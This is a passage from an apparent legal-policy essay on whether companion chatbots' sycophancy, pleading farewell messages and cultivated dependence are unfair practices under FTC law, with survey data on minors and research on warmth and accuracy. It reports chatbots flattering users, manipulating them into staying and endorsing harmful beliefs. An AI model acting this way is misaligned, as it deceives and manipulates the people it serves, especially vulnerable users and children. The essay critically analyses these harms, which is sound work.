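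That result has two possible explanations. People may recognize the trick and not mind it, in which case they need no protection, or the trick may be too mild to provoke the reaction that would protect them. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because its participants were judging a few lines of text from an app they had never used, and a stated intention to quit is weaker evidence than quitting. A company's records would show whether users who receive these messages actually leave.

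### Do warnings and settings help?

A company that is accused of hiding a risk will often answer that it warned people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested several possible warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot like the one that Cheng and colleagues had used. One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

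- the first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not human;
- the second said that it might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong;
- the third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief in its objectivity and their willingness to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings failed because users felt just as understood and cared for. People may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them.

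The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The fullest warning may have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. The average effects were still small, even though the warnings stayed on the screen for the whole conversation, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably do less.

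A warning worked much better in a different experiment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to shift their political views. A brief warning that such chatbots can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively, reduced the change in people's beliefs by about 48 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that a warning gives people a reason to resist a chatbot that challenges their views, but they have little wish to resist one that flatters them by agreeing.

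The companies' one good argument from these results is that the fuller warnings made people slightly less willing to return, and leaving is a way to avoid harm. They could add that the legal test is whether consumers had the information they needed, and that companies can't make them heed it. That is a fair answer when people can act on a risk once they know about it, as Harvester's customers could have done by leaving the fuel cap closed. It is weaker for flattery, because a user who knows that a chatbot agrees too readily still does not know which of its answers to discount.

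Personality settings look more promising. Naveed and Fain's accurate version differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions, and a company could let users switch between the two. Some users would then get a chatbot that stands by correct answers more often. But they would have to know they needed it, and participants liked that version less. Amazon also offered a setting, parental controls, and was still held liable. A court would presumably want to know how many users had found the switch and how the chatbot behaved before they did.

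None of these experiments tested reminders to take a break. Reminders might help people who have lost track of time, but they would be less useful against farewell tactics, which work on people who have already decided to leave. If a reminder persuaded someone to say goodbye, the chatbot could still use those tactics to keep them there.

### Does dependence take away the choice?

The two stages in *Orkin* are especially hard to apply to a user who becomes dependent. At the start, the user can easily leave but may have no reason to expect a problem, since the early conversations are pleasant. Months later, the problem may be obvious, but leaving may be hard. If so, the user never had both a warning and the means to avoid the harm at the same time.

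The evidence for this account is incomplete. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots slightly increased the share of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They did not show that any of these people tried to stop and failed.

A regulator's reasoning would be circular if it counted dependence both as the injury and as the reason nobody could avoid it. The second part of the test would then add nothing, and coffee and television dramas would fail it along with chatbots. The regulator should prove the two separately. Medical records or lost work could establish the injury. Repeated failed attempts to cut back, or accounts deleted and reopened within days, could show that users could not reasonably avoid it.

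How the company responds to those attempts also matters. A company that sends pleading notifications to someone who has stopped opening the app adds the kind of obstacle that the 1980 statement was meant to address. Merely selling an enjoyable chatbot does not add such an obstacle, even if some customers come to rely on it.

Switching to a competitor may also help dependent users less than others. A rival can offer another companion chatbot, but not the one that remembers the user's last two years. Orkin's customers were in a similar position, because competitors would treat their houses but would not match the fixed price. The comparison is limited because Orkin had promised that price in a contract, while a companion company may have promised nothing about letting users take their chatbot elsewhere.

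### The companies' case, and where it succeeds

Together, these points give the companies a strong defense. Adults know they are talking to a machine, which would explain why a banner telling them so changed nothing in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has to sign a long contract to use a chatbot, so dissatisfied users can switch. Switching can make a difference, because the audit of farewells found that manipulative replies were common on some apps and absent from one. Many users choose warmth over candor when researchers offer them both. If a chatbot becomes clingy, they get annoyed and think about leaving.

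The companies can also argue that the legal test does not depend on whether people choose well. Mufarrige quotes the FTC's statement in *International Harvester* that "The touchstone here is free consumer choice". The FTC went on to say that it does not look for evidence that the chosen product is inferior to its alternatives. In Mufarrige's own words, "individuals and families, not government" understand which products are best for them. On this view, the avoidability requirement exists to protect decisions like an adult's choice of an agreeable chatbot over a critical one.

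Most adults can reasonably avoid harm from farewell tactics, so this defense succeeds against a charge about them. The pressure is visible, it comes when the user is already thinking about leaving, and ignoring it takes one click. Three-quarters of the people who kept talking after a manipulative farewell repeated that they wanted to go, so they were still aware of their intention. The defense would fail if a company made leaving difficult, for example by hiding the exit button or charging users who leave.

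The argument that users can avoid the harm is less convincing for flattery. It holds for lavish praise, which users can recognize, and for people who want encouragement and know they are getting it. It fails when someone asks for advice and receives a one-sided answer that looks balanced, because that person has no particular reason to expect harm and the warnings researchers have tested do not reliably prevent it. This design's harm is the hardest for an adult user to avoid, although there is still little evidence that it causes substantial injury.

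When a company has cultivated users' dependence on a chatbot, the defense that they could reasonably have avoided the harm succeeds for those who can still cut back, a group that on present evidence includes most users. The defense is weak for those who have tried repeatedly to stop while the company worked to bring them back.

### Users in crisis or with delusions

A defense that works for most adults may not work for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. It is unclear whether the legal test is what such a person could have done to avoid the harm or what an ordinary user could have done.

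A company can't win just by showing that its chatbot's flattery doesn't harm most users. Some of Orkin's customers complained and had their old fee restored, but the court still held that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Coughenour accepted that notices and parental controls might have protected some of Amazon's customers, but still let the case proceed. Atleson also wrote that a practice can be unlawful even if it does not harm every customer.

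But in those cases, ordinary people lacked information that the company could have given them. The 2016 Amazon ruling discussed what it was reasonable to expect of customers, and an illness that prevents someone from using good information is a different kind of obstacle. The best authority for counting such an illness as a barrier to avoiding harm is the 1980 statement's example of fraudulent cures for cancer patients. But the sellers of those cures had sought out sick people. A general-purpose chatbot company has not, and it could argue that it cannot design every reply for its most fragile user.

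A regulator could meet that argument by defining the practice more narrowly, as a chatbot continuing to endorse a user's beliefs after the conversation has shown signs of psychosis or mania. Everyone affected by that practice would be showing those signs, and even the average member of the group could not reasonably be expected to discount the endorsement, because the illness impairs the judgment needed to do so. The practice needs a separate definition for suicidal users, many of whom understand that the chatbot is a machine but may be in no state to weigh what it tells them about dying.

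The narrower charge also makes it easier to hold the company responsible. In *Neovi*, McKeown wrote that a business can be liable for contributing to other people's schemes if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of its actions. OpenAI's estimates of user distress suggest that a company can often recognize the group at risk. If a user shows no signs of distress, the company can argue much more convincingly that it could not have known to respond differently.

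## Companion chatbots used by minors

A defense that works for most adults may also fail for minors, and each part of the three-part test changes when the user is a child or teenager. The FTC has counted as injury some experiences that it would probably dismiss as upset in an adult, such as exposure to talk of suicide in the Epic Games case. A child may not understand a risk, so the argument over whether the injury was avoidable shifts to what parents could have done. An order that protected only minors would leave adults' chatbots unchanged, provided the company can tell minors from adults.

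### How many minors use a chatbot as a companion

News reports often fail to distinguish between children who have used a chatbot and children who have a companion. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is the source of the widely reported figure that 72 percent of American teenagers have used an AI companion. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. Its definition of a companion gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but could also include ChatGPT or Claude if the teenager used them as companions. Futurism wrongly reported that the definition excluded chatbots like ChatGPT. The 72 percent includes anyone who had tried a companion once. Only 13 percent used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

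Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked the same age group about particular uses and found much lower figures. Sixteen percent used AI for casual conversation, and 12 percent used it for emotional support or advice (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026). Twelve percent of American teenagers is more than two million people.

Three newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents another Common Sense survey, published in October. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

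| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | The same | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, fall 2025 | Teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,032 users of AI, 9 to 17 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |
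| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | The same | Did so at least weekly | 13% |
| JED Foundation, reported by NPR | 5,500 students, 9 to 17 | Used AI for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely or anxious | Nearly two-thirds |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | 1,211 children, 9 to 17 | Ever used AI in their free time | 65% |

AI use rises quickly with age. In the October survey, 36 percent of 9-year-olds, 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used AI, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds and nearly half of teenagers used AI every week. In the March survey, 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 48 percent of those aged 16 or 17.

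When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 5 percent of children chose a chatbot and 56 percent chose a trusted adult. But 16 percent of the least happy children chose the chatbot, compared with 2 percent of the happiest. One in five AI users, and 42 percent of daily users, said it would be hard to go without AI for a month. That question covered homework help and search summaries as well as conversation, so it does not measure dependence on companion chatbots. In October, only 11 percent of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot".

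These surveys may miss children who hide their use. SSRS, the firm that ran the March survey, reached the children through their parents.

### What is known about harm to minors

The trials of flattery, relationship-seeking chatbots and farewell tactics were all done with adults, so the evidence about minors is mostly correlational. In the JED Foundation's survey, students who used AI when they were in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributed or distressed students were more likely to seek it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist who was not involved, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest both may happen.

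Common Sense Media found a similar correlation. More than half of the children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with a third of those who used it less than once a month or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes a November 2025 test in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account to examine ChatGPT's parental controls. The institute found weak age checks, delays before restrictions took effect, exposure to risky content and a way to make purchases in the chat. Common Sense Media has judged companion chatbots an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

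Such tests, like the audit of farewells, cannot show how often real users receive the same replies or whether the replies hurt them. Common Sense Media also has a stake in the result, because it backs legislation to ban companion chatbots for minors. A regulator should repeat the tests before relying on the results.

A company's own rules would be better evidence of a practice than a tester's transcript. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) cites press reports that Meta's internal guidance allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". If the FTC obtained and confirmed such a document, the company could not call the resulting conversations a malfunction. Other companies have had notice of the problem since August 2025, when 44 attorneys general wrote to chatbot makers, including Chai and Replika, about sexual conversations with children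 (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025).

### The Joe Camel case

The FTC has tried before to prove that a company unfairly attracted minors to an addictive product. From about 1987, R.J. Reynolds advertised Camel cigarettes with the cartoon character Joe Camel. The agency closed its investigation of the matter in 1994, but three years later it voted three to two to bring a case. The FTC's *Complaint* (1997) alleged that Reynolds had set out to appeal to younger smokers, and that Camel had become more popular among smokers under 18 than among adult smokers.

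On avoidability, the FTC alleged that many children and adolescents "do not adequately comprehend" the seriousness of nicotine addiction or the other dangers of smoking. It then alleged that the injury was "not reasonably avoidable by these consumers", meaning the minors themselves. It did not discuss what their parents could have done. In a chatbot complaint, the FTC could similarly argue that teenagers know a companion is a program but do not foresee how hard it may be to give up. But it would need to prove that companions are hard to give up, and the evidence for that is far weaker than it is for nicotine.

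Both dissenting commissioners accepted that smoking harms children, but objected that nobody had shown that the advertisements made more children smoke. *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga* (1997) said that "intuition alone" was not enough to issue a complaint. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III* (1997) agreed, and added that the agency should wait for settlement talks between the states and the tobacco companies, which might produce much the same restrictions.

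In November 1998, the tobacco companies agreed with the states to stop using cartoon characters. Two months later, the commissioners dropped the case against Reynolds in the FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999). Reynolds had asked for a dismissal that would prevent the FTC from suing again, arguing that the agency's lawyers had failed to prove causation. The commissioners refused because neither they nor the judge had ruled on the merits. The judge had said he was not convinced that proving causation required a "definitive, statistically significant scientific study", and the commissioners agreed that other evidence might be enough.

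A regulator that had internal documents and expert testimony but no trial on children could cite that remark. It would not resolve the dissenters' objection, however. In the Reynolds case, everyone agreed that the product caused disease, but it was doubtful whether the advertisements led people to start smoking. A chatbot company's own model writes what the child reads, so the link between the company and the child's exposure is easy to prove, but it is doubtful whether the messages caused the injury.

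### NGL Labs and messages written to hook teenagers

A more recent case involves conduct closer to a companion chatbot's. NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers invite anonymous messages from their friends. The FTC's *NGL Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company also sent users fake, computer-generated messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", then offered to reveal the sender to anyone who bought a weekly subscription. A founder said of the users, "These ppl addicted", according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement.

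The complaint alleged that NGL deliberately recruited minors. One executive wrote, "We need high schoolers not 20 something[s]", and a founder suggested approaching popular girls through cheerleading pages on Instagram. The founders had shared articles about the harm that earlier anonymous apps had caused. After the launch, users wrote to the company about bullying and suicide attempts. NGL did not ask users their age, and it told parents that "world class AI content moderation" would filter out bullying.

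The FTC charged the fake messages as deception. In its unfairness count, it alleged that NGL marketed an anonymous app to children and teenagers while knowing that such apps harm them. The FTC asserted in the complaint, without explanation, that users could not reasonably avoid the harm. The alleged facts could support that claim, since the teenagers thought friends had written to them and the company had reassured their parents. But NGL settled, so the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2024) contains no contested ruling on the point. The company paid $5 million, agreed to check users' ages and accepted a permanent ban on offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

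Two of the commissioners who voted for the case read it narrowly. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the unfairness count a novel theory and supported it because of how NGL had marketed this particular app, with conduct "tailormade to manipulate the vulnerable teenage psyche". He wrote that section 5 does not forbid all marketing of anonymous messaging to teenagers, noting that minors have free-speech rights and that anonymity can help a troubled teenager ask for help.

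Ferguson's reasoning would support a charge against a company that tunes a companion chatbot to plead with teenagers and then sells them more messages, but not a charge that companion chatbots are simply unsuitable for minors. NGL is also an imperfect precedent because its users believed the messages came from people they knew, while most users of a companion app know that a machine writes the messages.

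### When a parent's ability to intervene counts

Under the statute, it matters whether "consumers themselves" could have avoided the injury. When a child uses a product, the consumer may be the child or the person who pays. In the Amazon case, parents had lost the money, so the court considered what parents could have done. In the Reynolds complaint, the injury was to minors' health, and the FTC considered only what the minors could have done. A chatbot company would still argue that supervising a child is a parent's job. That argument is persuasive when a parent installs a companion app, understands what it does and has controls that work.

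Under the standard in *Orkin*, parents need a reason to expect the harm and a means of preventing it. They may have no reason to expect it if their child keeps the conversations private. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens' mental health*, cites a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 63.3 percent of those had told no one. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 53 percent of the children who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had not told a trusted adult. A company could answer that parents can ask their children. In the same survey, 44 percent of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

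Parents may also misjudge the product. Meador says familiar internet platforms have known risks and offer parental controls, whereas he calls chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation or physical harm a threat "of a wholly new order". A parent who has set limits on social media could reasonably think a homework assistant needs none.

The controls have gaps. OpenAI's depend on linking the parent's account to the child's, but a child can open a second account or use ChatGPT without signing in. In the March survey, 44 percent of those who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet, where the settings on a phone at home don't apply. Hwb says that Character.AI asked users for a date of birth and that they could easily enter a false one.

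A child's secret account should count against a company that made evasion easy after learning that children were using its product, as NGL allegedly did by never asking for an age. It should not count automatically, because a determined teenager can get around almost any control. The clearest case would be a chatbot that urges a child to keep their conversations secret from parents, because the company could hardly blame parents for failing to overcome an obstacle its own product created. A regulator would need transcripts or an audit to show that a particular product does this.

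### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit until a complete cutoff on November 25. Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) explains that, to find underage users, the company introduced a model that estimates users' ages from their interactions and other data.

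Some of the affected teenagers were relieved. One wrote on Reddit, "my addiction might be over finally", as quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. A few anonymous posts are weak evidence of how many felt that way, but they suggest that some users had found it hard to stop by themselves.

OpenAI continued to allow teenagers on ChatGPT but changed the service for them. It launched parental controls in September 2025 and began predicting users' ages in January 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. Under the rules for this version, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds users to take breaks. Parents who link accounts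 can set quiet hours and receive alerts in limited high-risk situations, but cannot read the conversations.

A later fix can show that an earlier one was feasible, as Harvester's 1980 warnings did. Character.AI's decision proves that it could stop these conversations, but giving up a group of users is expensive. OpenAI's rules are better evidence of a cheap fix because they change how the chatbot talks without taking it away. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a few paragraphs of instructions sharply reduced sycophancy. A company that knows a user is 14 would struggle to argue that it is too expensive to stop its chatbot from telling that user it will be lonely without them.

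A model may not follow its written rules. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models treat users under 18. The areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, but not emotional dependence. The Family Online Safety Institute's test predates the new version, so it cannot show whether the current protections work.

Protections that are on by default make harm easier to avoid because they do not depend on a parent knowing about the account. But they work only for minors whom the company identifies, and only on that company's product, so a 15-year-old whom Character.AI turns away can try another companion app.

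### How often age prediction is wrong

Much therefore depends on age prediction. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The page calls the system "not perfect" but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained of being placed in the teen version by mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports similar doubts about Character.AI's plans.

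An invented example shows why a single accuracy figure would not be enough. A service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. Its system correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults:

- minors missed: 10,000,000 × 0.10 = 1,000,000
- adults wrongly flagged: 90,000,000 × 0.05 = 4,500,000

The system classifies 94.5 percent of users correctly, yet a million minors get the adult product, and a third of the people in the teen version are adults. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more minors, it will also misclassify more adults. A regulator would need the error rates for both minors and adults, preferably broken down by age, since a 17-year-old is probably harder to tell from an adult than a 10-year-old is. Holyoak (2025) explains in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC's 2025 orders to chatbot companies include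 questions about their age limits and parental controls.

An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version is also more likely to get the error corrected than a teenager mistakenly placed in the adult version, because the adult has a reason to prove their age and the teenager may prefer to stay. OpenAI says that parents cannot verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf, so a parent who notices the mistake can only ask the child to fix it. This weakens any claim that parents can now avoid the harm.

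### What teenagers could lose

Restrictions on minors also have drawbacks for them. *72% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Companions, New Study Finds* reports that in the 2025 companion survey, 39 percent said they used the conversations to practice social skills, and only 6 percent spent more time with AI than with friends. Of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39 percent said a chatbot had told them where to find mental-health support. A ban might keep that information from some children who would not ask an adult, but the other 61 percent never received it, which weakens the case for leaving things as they are.

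Age checks also reduce privacy for both teenagers and adults. Adults who want to leave ChatGPT's teen version may have to give Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. But predicting age requires analyzing how everyone uses the service. If parents could read the conversations, a teenager who is afraid of a parent might stop asking for help.

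These objections apply most strongly to banning minors altogether, and much less to forbidding particular conduct, such as urging secrecy or pleading with a user who wants to leave. A teenager loses little support if the chatbot politely accepts a goodbye, and a company that made this the default for everyone would not need to check users' ages.

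## Weighing the benefits

A practice that injures people who could not reasonably avoid it can still be lawful, because the FTC must also show that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Chatbot companies can cite considerable benefits. Lonely people report feeling better after talking to a companion chatbot, and some users credit one with keeping them alive. How much of this benefit counts depends on what the FTC compares the product with.

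### Benefits of what?

Suppose a companion app comforts a million people and also pleads with them whenever they try to leave. If the FTC compares the app with no app at all, the comfort will almost always outweigh the harm from the pleading. If it compares the app with the same app minus the pleading, both versions provide the comfort, so the FTC has to weigh only the benefits and harms of the pleading itself.

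The law points to the second comparison. The FTC's 1980 statement counts benefits that "the sales practice also produces". Its example is a seller who leaves out complex technical data. The FTC would weigh the harm that buyers may choose less well against the benefit that they may pay a lower price. Ohlhausen (2016), in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, notes that in *International Harvester* the agency weighed the burns against the $2.8 million that Harvester had saved by not warning its customers, and did not consider how useful tractors are to farmers.

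In 2014, the FTC settled a case with Apple over children's purchases in games. Entering a password on an Apple device could open a fifteen-minute window in which a child could keep spending, and Apple had not told parents about it. Tens of thousands of customers reported unauthorized purchases. Commissioner Wright, who dissented, compared those complaints with about fifty billion app downloads, and a generous estimate of the losses with tens of billions of dollars in sales. The harm looked tiny on either comparison. The majority answered that the case concerned Apple's silence about the window. The benefit of that silence was that it saved Apple and its customers the trouble of one notice per device.

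Ohlhausen also reworked Wright's arithmetic. If a share *p* of customers suffer an unwanted purchase, and getting a refund takes time worth $11.95, a notice is worthwhile as long as its cost to everyone else, per transaction, is below:

*p* × $11.95 / (1 − *p*)

Wright had estimated *p* by dividing the unauthorized purchases by sales of Apple devices, which gave 0.08 percent and a limit of just under one cent. Ohlhausen divided them by sales in the App Store, which gave 4.6 percent and a limit of 58 cents. Changing the denominator made the acceptable cost of a notice about sixty times larger.

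Ohlhausen had voted for the settlement and was defending it, and no court chose between the two methods. But the majority's reading fits the statute better, since section 45(n) refers to the effects of an "act or practice". It also avoids an odd result of Wright's method, which would allow a company to do more harm the more successful its other products were.

The judge in the Amazon case reasoned much like the majority. Amazon had argued that customers prefer to buy without interruption. In excerpts published by the FTC, the judge answered that a streamlined experience is "not incompatible" with asking permission before a charge. Customers could have the benefit without the practice, so the benefit did not excuse it. Washington Legal Foundation's *Court's FTC v. Amazon Decision Endorses Agency's Disregard for Economic Analysis* (2016) accused the court of rubber-stamping the agency's case.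 TechFreedom's *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design* objected that the FTC's preferred designs might spoil a simple interface for everyone else. TechFreedom's comparison is the right one, because extra steps for other customers are a real drawback of changing the practice.

Much of the argument about benefits therefore depends on how a complaint defines the practice. If the FTC challenges messages that plead with users to stay, the alternative is the same companion with a polite goodbye. If it challenges a failure to warn people about flattery, the benefit is what the company saves by not warning them. Only a complaint against offering companion chatbots at all would require the FTC to weigh everything they do for their users.

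### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that companions help people comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), some of whom later studied farewell tactics. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they measured loneliness before and after participants talked to a chatbot, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In a separate study, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. People also underestimated how much better a companion would make them feel, so some who might benefit probably never try one.

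Another of their experiments comes closer to the comparison the law requires. It tested an empathetic companion against an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could perform only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained users' relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This is evidence that empathy itself benefits users, and a company could fairly cite it against an order that would make its chatbot cold. It doesn't show that flattery or pleas to stay add any benefit.

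A week is also too short to show whether the relief lasts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, calls it temporary. The review adds that a human friend can introduce a lonely person to other people. If a company cited the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues to show that relationship-seeking design did no average harm to health, it would also have to accept that the design produced no average benefit.

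Chatbots built for therapy have done better. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half, on average, among those who used it. But the trial compared Therabot only with no treatment, and Therabot's developers had trained it on conversations modeled on established therapy. The trial is a good reason not to ban therapeutic chatbots, but it isn't evidence that companion chatbots that beg users to stay are beneficial.

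The most serious benefit that users report, suicide prevention, is also the hardest to verify. The same review cites a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Even if only a few of them are right, that is an important benefit. Like complaints that a chatbot caused a death, their reports make a causal claim that is hard to verify, so a regulator that relies on transcripts to prove harm can hardly dismiss them. It can ask whether the feature it wants to change contributed to the help these users received.

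The FTC does not ordinarily count emotional impact as an injury. A company may still rely on emotional benefits, such as relief from loneliness, because nothing in section 45(n) excludes them. But a court would be inconsistent if it gave full weight to the comfort a companion chatbot provides and none to the distress it causes.

### Can a chatbot be warm without flattering?

If a chatbot cannot comfort people without agreeing with their mistakes, an order against flattery would also take away some of the comfort. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this by training five models on 1,617 real chatbot conversations, after rewriting the replies in a warmer style with the same content.

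The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about facts, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and the gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Companion apps attract people who are sad, so the users who most want warmth may get the least reliable answers.

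Two of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than training in general, caused the damage. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. The team trained three models on 15,870 similar conversations, and also trained versions on the same conversations with the tone of the replies unchanged. Those versions got worse too. On a truthfulness test, the score of Meta's Llama fell from 0.74 to 0.65, the same drop as after training on warm replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between casual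 conversations and exam-style questions. The two teams' results may differ partly because the models that stayed accurate after training on cold replies were larger, and small models are easier to damage.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues matters more for a regulator. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests. One version of each model was warm in every reply. The other matched its tone to the subject, so it was direct about mathematics, firm with users who held false beliefs, professional about medicine and warm when giving emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, the always-warm version scored lower in all three models, by 0.07 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the difference may come from the firm examples, which directly trained the other version to disagree with users.

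Warmth and flattery therefore overlap, but developers can partly separate them. To that extent, the comfort users get from a warm chatbot is not a benefit of flattery, just as convenient shopping was not a benefit of Amazon's failure to ask permission. The separation is far from complete, since matching the tone raised the share of Llama's replies without flattery from 3.7 to only 9.6 percent on one test.

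### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, a few months after it reversed the flattering update, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or confidant. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. When it removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because only paying users could choose it.

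The protests are evidence that users benefited. People complained about losing a product they liked, although they had a newer one, and some were willing to pay to get it back. Economists normally treat willingness to pay as a sign that customers value what they are buying.

Users' distress at losing a chatbot is also evidence of dependence. In their study of farewell tactics, De Freitas and colleagues cite a similar reaction among Replika users, who described something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. A customer who grieves for a product may value it highly, may have come to rely on it in a harmful way, or both. The price someone will pay to end the distress of losing a product is therefore a poor measure of how much better off the product made them.

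GPT-4o differed from its replacement in many ways, and subscribers who wanted it back mentioned its help with creative work as well as its warmth. It is therefore unclear from the protests how many would have objected if OpenAI had kept the model and made it less eager to agree. But the protests do show that a sudden change can hurt attached users, and a regulator should count that harm against any order that requires such a change.

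### What a remedy would cost

The 1980 statement requires the FTC to consider how a remedy would burden society as well as the company. The most immediate burden of an order against sycophancy could be colder answers. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to put accuracy first made some of them much colder, and they call this the "paternalism trap". Their example is a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by friends for saying so. A good answer says clearly that the earth is round and acknowledges the humiliation, but a model that has learned only to avoid agreement may just lecture the user on physics.

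Such a model can also become stubborn. In another example, a manager says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should not agree just because the manager insists, but it should agree if the manager provides a message in which the colleague admits it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can weaken a model's ability to respond to good evidence. An order based only on how often a chatbot agreed with its users would reward stubbornness.

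The effect of a fix also varies between models. When Shi and colleagues instructed Llama to be warm in every reply, its mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, while its medical reasoning score fell by half. A regulator that dictated the wording of a chatbot's instructions could easily make some products worse. It would do less damage by specifying the result and letting the company decide how to reach it.

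Free users might lose a subsidy if apps gave up farewell tactics. Most companion apps offer basic conversation for free and earn money from advertising, subscriptions and extras. If these tactics bring in revenue, an app that gives them up might show more advertisements or limit free messages. The subsidy is a legitimate benefit to weigh, but only to the extent that the company passes the revenue on to users instead of keeping it as profit. If the revenue comes from users whom the chatbot pressured into paying, the subsidy moves money from them to other customers.

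Testing would burden small firms most. Suppose a set of tests cost $100,000. That would be $10 per user for an app with 10,000 users, but a tenth of a cent per user for one with 100 million. An order could reduce this burden by requiring less testing from small firms, or by forbidding a practice that is easy to change. For example, changing how a chatbot says goodbye may take only a few lines of instructions.

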